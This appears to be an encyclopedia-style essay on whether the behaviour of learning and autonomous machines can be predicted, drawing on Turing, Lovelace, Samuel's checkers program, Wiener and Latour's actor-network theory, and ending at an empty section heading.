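# Predicting the behaviour of autonomous and learning machines from their design and inputs

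## What predicting a machine's behaviour means

Predicting a machine's behaviour means stating, before the machine acts, what it will or will not do. Engineers routinely do this for lifts, calculators and heating controls by working out the response from the design and the inputs. Prediction is harder when the machine senses its surroundings, acts on them and changes with experience. People disagree about how much harder, and why. Some hold that such a machine is still a tool, which returns what its makers and users put into it. Others follow the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a machine may transform what passes through it, so that its inputs are a poor guide to its outputs. The disagreement is partly about how machines work and partly about the word "predictable", which engineers, philosophers and the public use differently.

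### A thermostat, and one that learns

A wall thermostat illustrates most of the terms in a simple way. Suppose its maker designed it to switch the boiler on when the air falls below 19.5 °C, switch it off when the air rises above 20.5 °C, and leave it as it is in between. That rule is the thermostat's *specification*, its maker's description of the machine. The temperature at the sensor is the *input* and the signal to the boiler is the *output*. In the middle range, the input alone does not determine the output. At 20 °C the boiler may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm, so the thermostat has to store that fact. Whatever a machine stores that affects its next response is its *internal state*.

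The *environment* is everything outside the machine that affects its input or receives its output, including the room, the boiler, the weather and a child who leaves a window open. The boiler warms the room, and the room's temperature becomes the thermostat's next input, so the machine and its environment affect each other in a loop. The loop runs for weeks without a person deciding when to switch the boiler on or off. The thermostat is *autonomous* in this sense, which doesn't imply that it has free will or a mind.

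A thermostat can also have a dial and some memory. Each night its program averages the temperatures the household has chosen for each hour of the week over the past month, then heats to those averages. Two such thermostats leave the factory identical. A month later, one heats a night nurse's flat at four in the morning and the other stays off until seven, though nobody has changed the program in either. Each is a *learning system*, a machine whose rule for responding comes from data or experience, or changes with them. The distinction between learning and merely having internal state depends partly on how we describe the machine, since the simple thermostat also keeps a trace of the past. People tend to speak of learning when the trace changes the rule itself (here, the target temperature) and not just the machine's state under a fixed rule.

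Learning also makes the word "specification" ambiguous. The learning thermostat's program contains the averaging procedure but no target for Monday at seven. The makers of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, have a training procedure and often written rules of conduct, which describe quite different things. Saying that someone knows the specification therefore means little without stating which description is meant.

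### Determinism and predictability

Both thermostats are *deterministic*, meaning that their present state and inputs fix their next state and output. *Determinism and Indeterminism* calls this condition unique evolution. If a system returns to the same state under the same conditions, the same sequence of states follows.

A behaviour is *predictable* when a given predictor, with given knowledge and time, can forecast it before it happens. Predictability therefore depends on the predictor as well as the system, unlike determinism, which is a property of the system alone. A member of the household who had kept a list of the month's dial settings could work out the thermostat's target for Monday by hand. The engineer who wrote the program could not do so without the list, even though the thermostat is deterministic.

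Determinism and predictability have been confused since the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in the universe and could calculate the whole future from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* separates the two. Determinism holds if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes the way things go afterwards; whether humans or other finite agents can work out the result is a logically separate question. In *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, the physicist Bricmont gives the example of a clock locked in a drawer, which is still deterministic even though nobody can tell where its hands are. Bricmont adds that Laplace never promised perfect forecasts. The passage comes from a book about probability, which Laplace thought necessary because people will always remain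 infinitely far from such an intelligence.

A machine that behaves randomly can also be predictable in some respects. For example, a thermostat might use an electronic die to set how many minutes, from one to six, it waits before its next reading. An observer could predict that the reading will come within six minutes, but not exactly when.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns the relation into a quantity. Its definition starts from a family of predictors limited by some budget of computing power, memory, time or data. Each predictor gives probabilities for an outcome, such as whether a system's answer will be correct, and receives a penalty according to how far off it was. Unpredictability is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family:

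unpredictability = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ]

F is the family of predictors, and p̂ is one of them. H is the history of the system, its users and its earlier outputs. V is the outcome to forecast, v is what actually happens, and S is the penalty. For a yes-or-no outcome, S can be the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The resulting number depends on the family as well as the machine.

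The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, and a simple curve with that single feature predicts them well. Predicting the failures of two others requires both windingness and fog. Simple curves cannot predict the failures of the last two even with both features, though perhaps a richer family of predictors would find a pattern. If the family contains every computable function and everything is deterministic, unpredictability drops to zero, although finding the perfect predictor would be intractable. If real chance is involved, some unpredictability remains whatever the predictor. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Low unpredictability does not mean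 that a machine performs well, since one that always fails is perfectly predictable. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a test of how well one can predict the successes of language models, also defines predictability relative to a set of predictors. It limits both their computing power and the information they can use, for instance by withholding the model's outputs.

### Turing's clicking wheel

The smallest worked example comes from Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that also contains Alan Turing's reply to Ada Lovelace's objection that machines originate nothing. A wheel clicks round through 120 degrees once a second unless someone outside the machine stops it with a lever. It has three positions, which serve as its internal states, and a lamp lights in the third. The lever is the input and the lamp is the output. One small table holds the whole rule of motion:

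| Lever | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Stop | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the wheel starts in state 1 and the lever is set to go, go, stop, go, the wheel clicks to state 2 and then to state 3, stays there while the lever is at stop, and then clicks back to state 1. The lamp is lit only in state 3, so over the four steps it is off, on, on, off.

This forecast used the table, the starting position and all four lever settings. Someone who has the table and the starting position but does not know how the person will set the lever can only say what would follow from each choice.

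A computer is a machine of the same type with far more states. Turing estimated that the machine then working at Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000, a number some 50,000 digits long. The table would be too large to print, but the program is a compact rule for calculating any entry.

Turing thought this kind of prediction was closer to being practical than Laplace's. In the universe as a whole, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. By contrast, Turing's "discrete state machines" jump from one quite definite state to another, so a slight error disappears at each jump instead of growing. If the wheel stops at 119 degrees instead of 120, it is still in state 2, the lamp is still off, and state 3 is still next.

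Errors do grow under a rule that Bricmont uses as an example. The rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.14142, it gives 0.4142, 0.142, 0.42 and 0.2. Starting from 0.14147, it gives 0.4147, 0.147, 0.47 and 0.7. The starting numbers were 0.00005 apart, and after four steps the results are 0.5 apart. The rule involves no randomness, but someone who had measured the starting number to only four decimal places could not have predicted which result would follow.

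A digital computer can carry out Bricmont's rule, which shows the limit of Turing's contrast. His argument covers physical disturbances too small to push the machine from one state into another, but not mistakes about which state the machine is in. Turing held that, even with real machines, anyone who knows the present state fairly well will know later states fairly well, however many steps have passed. This is true of the angle of a wheel but not, in general, of the contents of a memory, because a forecaster who has 164,999 of 165,000 binary digits right may still get every later state wrong.

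The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* that a defining feature of digital machines is that changing a single bit can have the most drastic consequences. When someone challenged the claim, Dijkstra (1992) answered with a one-page argument in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*. Suppose that flipping one bit never changed the stored value by more than 1. At most n flips turn any arrangement of n bits into any other, so no two values could differ by more than n, and ten bits would cover only the range from 0 to 10. Ordinary binary notation covers 0 to 1,023 with ten bits because some bits are worth far more than others, with the leading bit worth 512. Covering the same range without such heavy bits would take 1,023 bits. Many wrong bits do no harm, for example in a part of memory that the program never reads again, but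 a forecaster cannot assume that any given error will be harmless.

### Exact, bounding and statistical predictions

An *exact prediction* names the machine's output on a particular occasion, for example that the boiler will come on at 6.42 tomorrow morning. A forecast can also be useful without naming the output. A *bounding prediction* states that the output will stay within some set, or never enter it, such as that the thermostat will never keep the boiler on above 20.5 °C. A *statistical prediction* gives a frequency over many occasions, for instance that the boiler will run for about a third of January.

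These predictions require different kinds of knowledge. Predicting the minute requires knowing the thermostat's state and how the room's temperature changes overnight. The ceiling of 20.5 °C follows from the rule alone, as long as the sensor and the switch work. Some ceilings hold even for a thermostat that learns. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so if the learning thermostat's dial stops at 25 °C, its learned target cannot reach 26 °C, whatever settings the household chooses. The January figure requires records of earlier winters rather than knowledge of the rule, and it fails if the coming winter is unlike them.

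Exact prediction is often undesirable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a language model that writes a marketing speech: the client hopes for surprising words but wants to know in advance that none will be offensive. The paper also argues that, for general-purpose systems, verifying every case is no longer feasible and reporting an average is no longer enough. An average of 62.5 per cent is little help to a passenger setting out on a foggy mountain road. The paper recommends estimating a probability for that particular trip, given the route and the weather. This is still a statistical prediction, but about a much narrower class of trips.

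### The builder, the observer and the copy

Who is predicting matters just as much. The builder has the program, and Turing was right that anyone with a discrete-state machine's table can in principle predict its behaviour. In practice, the builder may not know the machine's state and inputs, as with the learning thermostat once it is installed in someone's hall, or may not have time to work through the steps. Turing also allowed that engineers using largely experimental methods might build a machine that works without being able to describe satisfactorily how it operates.

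An observer has only a record of inputs and outputs, which is nearly enough to predict the wheel. Someone who has watched the lever and lamp for a while will spot the pattern and, once the lamp lights, can forecast as well as the builder. But Turing noted that one cannot normally tell from observation whether a machine contains a random element, because a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π produces a similar effect. The builder of such a machine could calculate every choice, even though the choices look random to an observer.

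The remaining method is to run a copy of the machine first, which requires no insight into its rule. Turing showed that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine. To give a prediction, the copy must start in the same internal state, receive the same inputs and finish before the original does. If the original throws a real die, the copy's die may fall differently, so repeated runs give frequencies instead of an exact answer. A related method is to inspect the system's actual output before anyone uses it, as content filters on chatbots do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats this as easier than forecasting the output, especially where safety is concerned, though cost or privacy can rule it out.

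### What lay people mean by "predictable"

Most users of a machine are observers, and they may predict it better or worse than they think they can. In *Perceived System Predictability*, published in July 2026, Schuff, Adel and Vu present a questionnaire that measures how able people feel to predict a system. They asked 20 online crowdworkers what understanding an AI system meant to them, and another 20 what it meant to feel able to predict one. From the answers and from uncertainty theory they drew three aspects of the feeling: epistemic (whether the user has seen enough of the system's responses), aleatory (whether the system seems consistent or partly random) and effective (the overall sense of knowing what it will do). They used ratings from six experts and written interviews with 25 crowdworkers to help narrow down 60 candidate statements. They then had another 200 people rate a fictional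 program that sorted coloured shapes, and kept six statements. The three aspects were hard to separate in these ratings, where they correlated at roughly 0.9 and a single scale fitted about as well as three.

Another 200 people studied 20 outputs of a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and then predicted its labels for new sentences. Adding random noise to the program made their predictions worse but did not make it feel less predictable. The way the program displayed its reasons affected how predictable it felt, without changing how accurately people predicted its labels. Each noisy version had only 25 participants, and the program was far simpler than a chatbot, so the gap between felt and actual predictability may differ in size for other systems. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for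 knowledge of the program. In the shape task, where nobody has a prior opinion about the right answer, people's ratings broadly followed how predictable the program was.

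## Does a machine only do what its makers put into it?

Many people believe that a machine can only do what its makers put into it, and that if it surprises them, this shows only that they overlooked something in their own design. The best-known version of this view comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the Engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" (quoted in Sylvie Delacroix, *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, 2021).

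Taken literally, Lovelace's second remark leaves open whether the Engine might also do things that nobody knew how to order. Turing restated it as the stronger claim that a machine can only do what we tell it to do, and people still argue about that version. He thought Lovelace was describing the machines of her day and had no evidence that they could originate anything. But he pointed out that if any discrete-state machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage and speed.

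The American computer scientist Arthur Samuel argued forcefully in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine does only what people put into it. He was replying to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had attacked that view in the same journal four months earlier. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in", Samuel wrote, except when the machine malfunctions, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Both men used the same example, a checkers (draughts) program that Samuel had written and that learned to play better than he did.

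### The argument in four steps

The view rests on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. The program fixes the machine's output.
2. The makers chose the program.
3. So the output comes from the makers.
4. So the output holds nothing beyond what the makers intended.

The first step is true of a working deterministic machine if we also count its internal state and its inputs, such as the learning thermostat's month of dial settings. If the machine contains a random element, the program determines only the probability of each output.

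A machine's makers choose its code. In a learning system, that code is a procedure for arriving at a rule, and the rule the machine ends up following also depends on the data.

The third step is true if "comes from" means that the makers' choices are among the causes of the output and that none of those causes is supernatural. But if it means that the makers are the only source, the step is false for any machine that takes inputs from someone else, such as the thermostat, which averages temperatures the household chose.

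The fourth step does not follow from the others, even when the makers are the only source. People can intend a rule without intending, or even knowing, everything it implies. A puzzle that Turing mentions for another purpose illustrates this: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The question determines the answer, but someone who understands the question perfectly still has to work out that it is 81 (8 + 1 = 9, and 9² = 81). A programmer who tells a computer to try every number in the range has in a sense put 81 into the machine, but may not know the answer until the computer prints it.

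The first two steps of the argument establish only that the makers' choices have consequences. Yet the argument treats the machine as what Latour called an intermediary, which passes those choices on unchanged.

### Turing's reply on surprise

Turing considered a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", and explained that he did too little calculation to know what to expect, or did it carelessly. For example, he might assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget that he had assumed it, and be surprised by the result of the experiment. He expected critics to object that such surprises come from a creative act in his own mind and reflect no credit on the machine. He responded that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the cause is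 a person or a book.

Turing thought that people who believe machines can't surprise us are assuming that a mind which takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at the same moment. He considered philosophers and mathematicians especially prone to this mistake, because the assumption is often useful and they forget that it is false. They then conclude that working out consequences has no value. Yet that is most of what a computer does, and most of what a mathematician does when proving a theorem from axioms.

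Turing also suggested that the argument applies to people. Someone who produces "original work" can't be certain that it didn't grow out of what a teacher taught them, or result from following well-known general principles. If an output were unoriginal whenever it could be traced to other people's choices, teachers would deserve the credit for much of what their pupils do. Samuel's answer was that people have wills and machines don't. But this is a separate premise, which doesn't follow from the fact that a program fixes a machine's output, because on many views of the brain something similar fixes a person's.

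### Surprise and origination

Delacroix (2017), in *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*, argued that Turing dismissed Lovelace too quickly by treating her claim about originating things as a claim about surprising people. The surprises Turing described are trivial, since everyone expects hurried calculations to go wrong, and they depend entirely on the person who is surprised. Delacroix's later article adds examples in which originality and surprise occur separately. An unrecognised artist may use new methods and surprise nobody, while someone who follows instructions exactly may surprise a whole audience. An attentive mother can't anticipate what her toddler will do each day, but she doesn't necessarily call the toddler original.

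Delacroix holds that originating something requires not only novelty but also the ability to question and change the conventions one works within. The result must also have some future, for instance by starting a new practice. Her essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), applies this view to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its "move 37" was legal, but none of the experts had seen its value, and it made them reconsider how they understood the game. Delacroix accepts that the surprise was far from trivial, but she denies that AlphaGo originated anything, because it could not interpret the shared expectations that it upset.

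The objection succeeds against Turing's substitution of surprise for origination, since surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. It gives much less support to the view that a machine only does what its makers put into it. AlphaGo's makers had not deliberately put Move 37 into it, and the move changed how experts thought. In Delacroix's account, a certain kind of understanding was missing. One can agree with her and still hold that nobody could have named the move beforehand.

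Turing's remarks about learning answer Lovelace better than his remarks about careless calculation. He noted that someone who teaches a machine is often largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, so he found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that Turing's interest in learning machines belongs with his reply to Lovelace, and that commentators have wrongly connected it with the mathematical objection. That objection holds that theorems such as Gödel's reveal limits on machines that human minds escape.

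Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, attributes to Turing the view that a computer can think only if its behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who has its program. Being unpredictable to people without the program would be too easy. Abramson imagines a composer who hides her own old symphonies in a program and dies without telling anyone how it works. The audience can't predict the music, but nobody who learned the truth would say that the computer had originated it. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones, which was also a challenge only for people without the program.

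The distinction explains why Turing cared how a machine came by its abilities. In a passage from 1951 that Abramson quotes, Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences to build up a structure someone had intended all along would be a gross form of cheating, almost like hiding a man inside. In a broadcast the same year, he said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that we had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated it. This condition is weaker than Abramson's, because we may fail to anticipate something we could have worked out. Turing also allowed that a teacher can predict a learning machine's behaviour to some extent, so he did not require complete unpredictability.

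### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Samuel's program is a good test of these claims because he recorded in some detail what he put into it. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote its program. No method known at the time guaranteed even a draw, and tracing every possible game at three moves per billionth of a second would have taken some 10²¹ centuries.

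The program instead looked a few moves ahead. It generated every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on, for at least three moves and as many as twenty when captures were pending. It then scored the position at the end of each line of play by adding up measured features of the board, such as how freely each side could move, each multiplied by a weight for its importance.

The program chose a move by working backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies leading to positions that score +9 and −4, and another allows replies leading to +3 and +2. The first move is worth −4 and the second +2, so the program plays the second.

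All of this works without learning. The program learned by changing the features and the weights. Samuel had it act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same scoring formula throughout a game, while Alpha revised its formula after every move. To do this, Alpha compared the score it had given directly to the position at its previous turn with the score it now obtained by looking ahead from the new position. The second score served as a check on the first because looking further ahead gives a more reliable score.

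If the earlier score was +5 and the new one is +12, the difference, which Samuel called delta, is +7, so the earlier score was probably too low. Features that had counted in Alpha's favour should have had more weight, and those that had counted against it less. The program kept a running record of how well the sign of each feature's contribution matched the sign of delta. It gave the feature with the best record the largest weight, scaled the others relative to it, and reversed the sign of any feature whose contribution tended to have the opposite sign to delta. It used 16 features at a time and held 22 in reserve. A feature that had the weakest record on eight moves went to the back of the reserve list, and the one at the front took its place.

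If Alpha won the game, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the leading weight in Alpha's formula to zero. Samuel included this drastic change because small improvements can lead to a formula that no further small change improves, although a much better one exists elsewhere. In a first series of 28 games, starting from equal weights, the program discarded and replaced 29 features.

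Samuel put in the rules of checkers, the method of looking ahead, the list of possible features and the procedure for revising the weights. He also fixed the most important feature, the advantage in pieces, and did not let the program alter it. If he had reversed its sign, he noted, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, better and better. But he did not put in the final weights or choose the final 16 features, and he deliberately left out standard openings and other expert advice. The weights followed from the program and the games it played, so he could have found them in advance only by doing the same calculations.

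The program also did things that Samuel did not want. Two kings against one is nearly always a winning position. An early version with a store of such positions could look ahead, find that every available move still led to a win, and have no basis for choosing the move that brought the win closer. Several early attempts at learning failed because they lacked what Samuel called a sense of direction. To correct this, he reduced a score slightly for each move it lay in the future, so that a quick win counted for more than a slow one. The aimless play followed strictly from rules Samuel had specified. If every such consequence is a "subsidiary intention" of the programmer, then Samuel intended the aimless play even while he was trying to make the program win. He can defend his thesis with this phrase only by stretching "intention" to cover results that the programmer neither wanted nor expected.

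In a later draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel described the program's improvement as "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method. The program's knowledge of what matters in checkers came from experts, by way of the programmer, which supports his claim that people supplied the material. However, the same draft reports that even players who were not masters found weaknesses in a later version and led it into positions that it played very badly. Samuel had expected that version to be vastly better with more training. Although he had written every line of the program, he could not at first see how to fix the weaknesses.

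### Wiener on understanding that comes too late

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, drew the opposite lesson from the checkers program. He agreed that the list of features the program could consider was rigid, but he credited it with originality in its tactics, which its makers might not foresee at all, and in the detailed weighting of its strategy. He wrote that a program that beats its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice has escaped "the completely effective control of the man who has made" it. He argued more generally that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and can be dangerous as a result.

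Outperforming its designer does not by itself make a machine original, since even a pocket calculator multiplies faster than the engineer who designed it. Wiener's more important argument is that understanding a machine may take far longer than the machine takes to act. He conceded that we may, in principle, eventually be able to understand any machine we can build. But if understanding takes too long, our criticism of what the machine does may come too late to be useful. Similarly, a driver who perceives and reacts too slowly may hit the wall before touching the brake, even though the brake works.

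People may have a switch that would stop a machine but lack the information they need to know when to use it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles can't stand because their nerves don't signal where their limbs are. In another of his examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory might go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped.

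Much of what Samuel and Wiener said is compatible. Samuel described where a machine's output comes from, while Wiener asked whether anyone can know the output in time to act on it. Samuel's checkers program took about 30 seconds to choose a move. He could have inspected every step of the calculation and checked the move by hand, but probably not before the game was over. The two disagreed directly only about Samuel's inference that whatever a machine appears to intend, its programmer must have intended.

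### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Claude, the language model made by the AI company Anthropic, is a much more powerful machine and provides a harder test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

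Samuel's slogan is true in the sense that the hypothesis follows from axioms mathematicians had accepted for generations, so the axioms already contained it. But they also contained every theorem people have proved from them, and we don't credit those theorems to whoever wrote down the axioms. In this sense, the slogan is as true of a mathematician as it is of Claude.

The slogan is false if it means that a machine does only what its makers intended. Alpöge intended to find a proof, and may have intended much of the overall approach. But nobody at Anthropic can have intended every step, because nobody had known a proof in the 167 years since Bernhard Riemann stated the conjecture. Alpöge's remark is about who was ahead towards the end, and doesn't settle how many of the leading ideas came from each side. Even if most of them were Alpöge's, the remark implies that Claude supplied steps that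 Alpöge did not yet have.

The case also shows that some kinds of prediction are much harder than others. Predicting exactly what Claude would write required already having the proof, so anyone able to do it would have solved the problem first. If someone had run a copy of Claude beforehand, the copy would have made the discovery instead. It was easy, however, to make the bounding prediction that any proof Lean accepted would be correct. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by its rules, so people could be confident of this whatever the proof contained, provided Lean itself worked properly.

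Wiener's delay was harmless here. Reading 17 million lines at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months, so people knew that the proof was correct well before anyone could have read it through. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed both. The delay is more dangerous when a machine trades shares or steers a car, because the machine acts in the meantime.

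### What a defender of Samuel can still maintain

None of this contradicts Samuel's denial that machines work by magic. The checkers program's code, its stored numbers and its opponents' moves completely explained every output. The same is true of Claude if we add the text it learned from and the instructions it received, even if nobody can yet give the explanation in a form that people can follow. Neither case shows that the machine had a will, since a machine without one could just as well produce Turing's surprises and Wiener's examples of originality.

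A defender can also point out that people set the goal and many of the limits. Samuel decided that the checkers program should gain pieces, and learning could not reverse that. The program also could not make an illegal move or weigh a feature missing from his list. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Knowing what the makers put in can therefore support firm predictions about what a machine will never do, even when it does not help predict the machine's next move.

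Samuel was partly concerned about blame. An early paper by Wiener had described the dangers of machines as those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and in draft comments on that paper, Samuel (1981) wrote that this was still true. He regretted that Wiener had later become, in Samuel's words, almost paranoid about automation, and he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". People often have to answer for consequences they did not foresee, so one can accept that the failings are human without accepting that the makers foresaw the result.

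Defenders of the slogan that a machine only does what its makers put into it must give up the inference that the makers therefore know what it will do. The slogan covers the checkers weights, the dithering kings and the Riemann proof only if "put in" includes everything that follows from what the makers did, whether or not anyone has worked it out. In that sense, the slogan is true of every machine that works as built, including those that nobody can predict.

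## Latour's distinction between intermediaries and mediators

Bruno Latour (1947–2022) argued for most of his career that machines, like everything else, almost always change what passes through them in ways that matter. The slogan that a machine returns only what people put into it assumes that they don't. With Michel Callon, John Law and others, Latour developed actor-network theory, an approach to sociology that explains events by tracing the connections between people and things. In this theory, an "actor" is anything that makes a difference to what happens, such as a person, a vaccine or a door. Every actor depends on many others to act.

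*Reassembling the Social* (Latour, 2005) introduces the theory and the two terms. An *intermediary* "transports meaning or force without transformation", so that "defining its inputs is enough to define its outputs". A *mediator* changes what it is supposed to carry. Latour wrote of mediators that "their input is never a good predictor of their output" and that we have to take their specificity into account every time.

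Latour's example of silk and nylon helps to explain "specificity". Suppose that rich people wear silk and poorer people wear nylon. If the fabrics merely display a class difference that would exist anyway, they are intermediaries, and any other two fabrics would have done as well. But if the feel and sparkle of silk helped to create the difference, the fabrics are mediators, and understanding the difference requires knowing something about silk.

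### Roles, and the work of keeping them

Latour used the two terms to name roles that the same thing can take up and lose, rather than to separate simple tools from complicated machines. A properly working computer is his example of a complicated intermediary, but if it breaks down, it may turn into "a horrendously complex mediator". An everyday conversation may be a long chain of mediators, because people's passions and opinions can change its direction at any moment. A panel of distinguished academics may be an intermediary if it only rubber-stamps a decision that someone made elsewhere.

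An overhead projector can change from an intermediary to a mediator when it breaks down. While a lecture goes well, nobody thinks about the projector. When it fails, repairers gather round to adjust a lens and tighten a bulb. The audience now notices that the projector has many parts, that each can fail separately, and that several people know how to mend them. Latour uses "blackboxing" for the process that hides these parts and people again once the projector works.

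Latour also held that mediators are the normal case. He called a faithful intermediary "a rare exception" and said that anyone who finds one has to explain what extra work made it faithful. As a claim about frequency, this looks false, because light switches and calculators routinely do what people expect. It is more plausible as a claim about effort. Two calculators agree because engineers designed and tested the chips, manufacturers settled on the same digits and signs, and teachers taught children what the keys mean. People forget this work as long as it succeeds. A forecast that a machine will keep behaving as it always has therefore depends on other people's maintenance as well as on the machine.

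### How a gun or a speed bump changes a plan

Latour uses *technical mediation* to mean the ways in which artefacts alter what people do. He set out the idea in three lectures, shortened them into one long paper, *On Technical Mediation* (Latour, 1994), and later turned the paper into a book chapter, *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*. The chapter's example of a gun starts from two American slogans. People who want to restrict gun sales say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association answers that people kill people.

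Latour compared the slogans by asking what happens to a man's plan when he picks up a gun. The man is angry and wants revenge, but he isn't strong enough to get it without the gun. If he then does exactly what he had planned, the gun is only a tool and the Association is right. If the gun's "script" takes over, the man has become the intermediary. "Script" is the sociologist Madeleine Akrich's term for the conduct that a design presupposes. Latour thought a third outcome was more common, in which the man and the gun together pursue a goal that neither had before. For example, the man had only wanted to hurt someone, but now that he is holding a gun he wants to kill. "You are a different person with the gun in your hand", Latour wrote, and he thought the gun is different too when it is in someone's hand rather than in a drawer.

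The story illustrates the idea but does not prove it, because Latour stipulates what the man wanted before he picked up the gun and what he would have done without it. To show that a gun changed a real man's goal, an investigator would need to find out both.

His other example is a speed bump on a university campus, which the French call a sleeping policeman. Some drivers ignore signs to slow down for the students' sake, but slow down for the bump to protect their suspension. The chancellor, watching from a window, sees only the slower traffic she wanted. The engineers have also moved their instruction from words into concrete, where it stays day and night after they have gone home. Latour calls this *delegation*.

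The bump transforms drivers' reasons for slowing down, but it makes their driving more predictable than the signs did. Latour's essay *The Sociology of a Few Mundane Artifacts* describes a stronger case, a car whose seat belt straps the driver in automatically when the door closes. With an ordinary belt, a forecast that the driver would wear it depended on the driver's conscience. Now anyone can make the bounding prediction that, as long as the mechanism works, no one will drive this car unbelted unless the door is wide open. Artefacts that change what people do can therefore make people easier to predict, which fits badly with a definition that ties mediation to poor prediction.

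### A calculator, a thermostat and a chatbot

Because the terms name roles, one can't say in general whether calculators or chatbots are mediators. The answer depends on the occasion and on what counts as the input. An observer can often tell by swapping the machine for another of its kind and by giving the same machine the same input again. If the output stays the same in both cases, that particular machine added nothing beyond what the input determined.

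A pocket calculator is an intermediary when someone types 17 × 23, because she would get the same answer, 391, from a phone or a careful friend with a pencil. The answer to 2 + 3 × 4 depends on the type of calculator. A simple one that works through the keys in order shows 20, and a scientific one, which multiplies first, shows 14. Both work as their makers intended, but a user who doesn't know which type she has can't predict the answer from the keys alone. A fault has a similar effect. Many displays build each digit from seven bars, and when the upper-left bar fails, a 9 looks like a 3, so the answer to 17 × 23 reads 331.

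Suppose someone swaps the night nurse's learning thermostat, after its month of learning, with the one from the other flat. At four the next morning it heats the bedrooms of people who are asleep, while the thermostat it replaced would have stayed off at the same room temperature. The current sensor reading therefore does not define the output, so the thermostat is a mediator if that reading is the only input. If the input also includes the whole month of dial settings, the thermostat is an intermediary.

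Even then, the thermostat may produce something that nobody put in. Suppose a couple disagree about the temperature on Monday mornings, and over four Mondays they set the dial to 16, 22, 16 and 22 °C. The thermostat learns a target of 19 °C, the average of the four settings, which neither of them ever chose but anyone could have predicted with simple arithmetic.

A chatbot can act as an intermediary and then as a mediator within a few minutes. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, it will very probably answer Canberra whatever the wording, and so will a competitor's chatbot. Suppose the user, a tenant, then asks for a polite letter about a broken boiler. The draft mentions the landlord's legal duties and sets a deadline of fourteen days. She had thought of neither, but she likes the firm tone and sends it. She wanted a repair and is now starting a dispute, so, like the man with the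 gun, she has ended up with a new goal.

To find out whether this happened, a researcher could ask tenants to write down what they want before they open the chatbot, and compare that with what they send. Other tenants with the same complaint could use a different chatbot or a printed template. If the letters and later disputes differ between groups, the particular chatbot made a difference. The researcher could also repeat one request several times. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the deadline may appear in one draft and not in the next.

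### What Latour said about artificial intelligence

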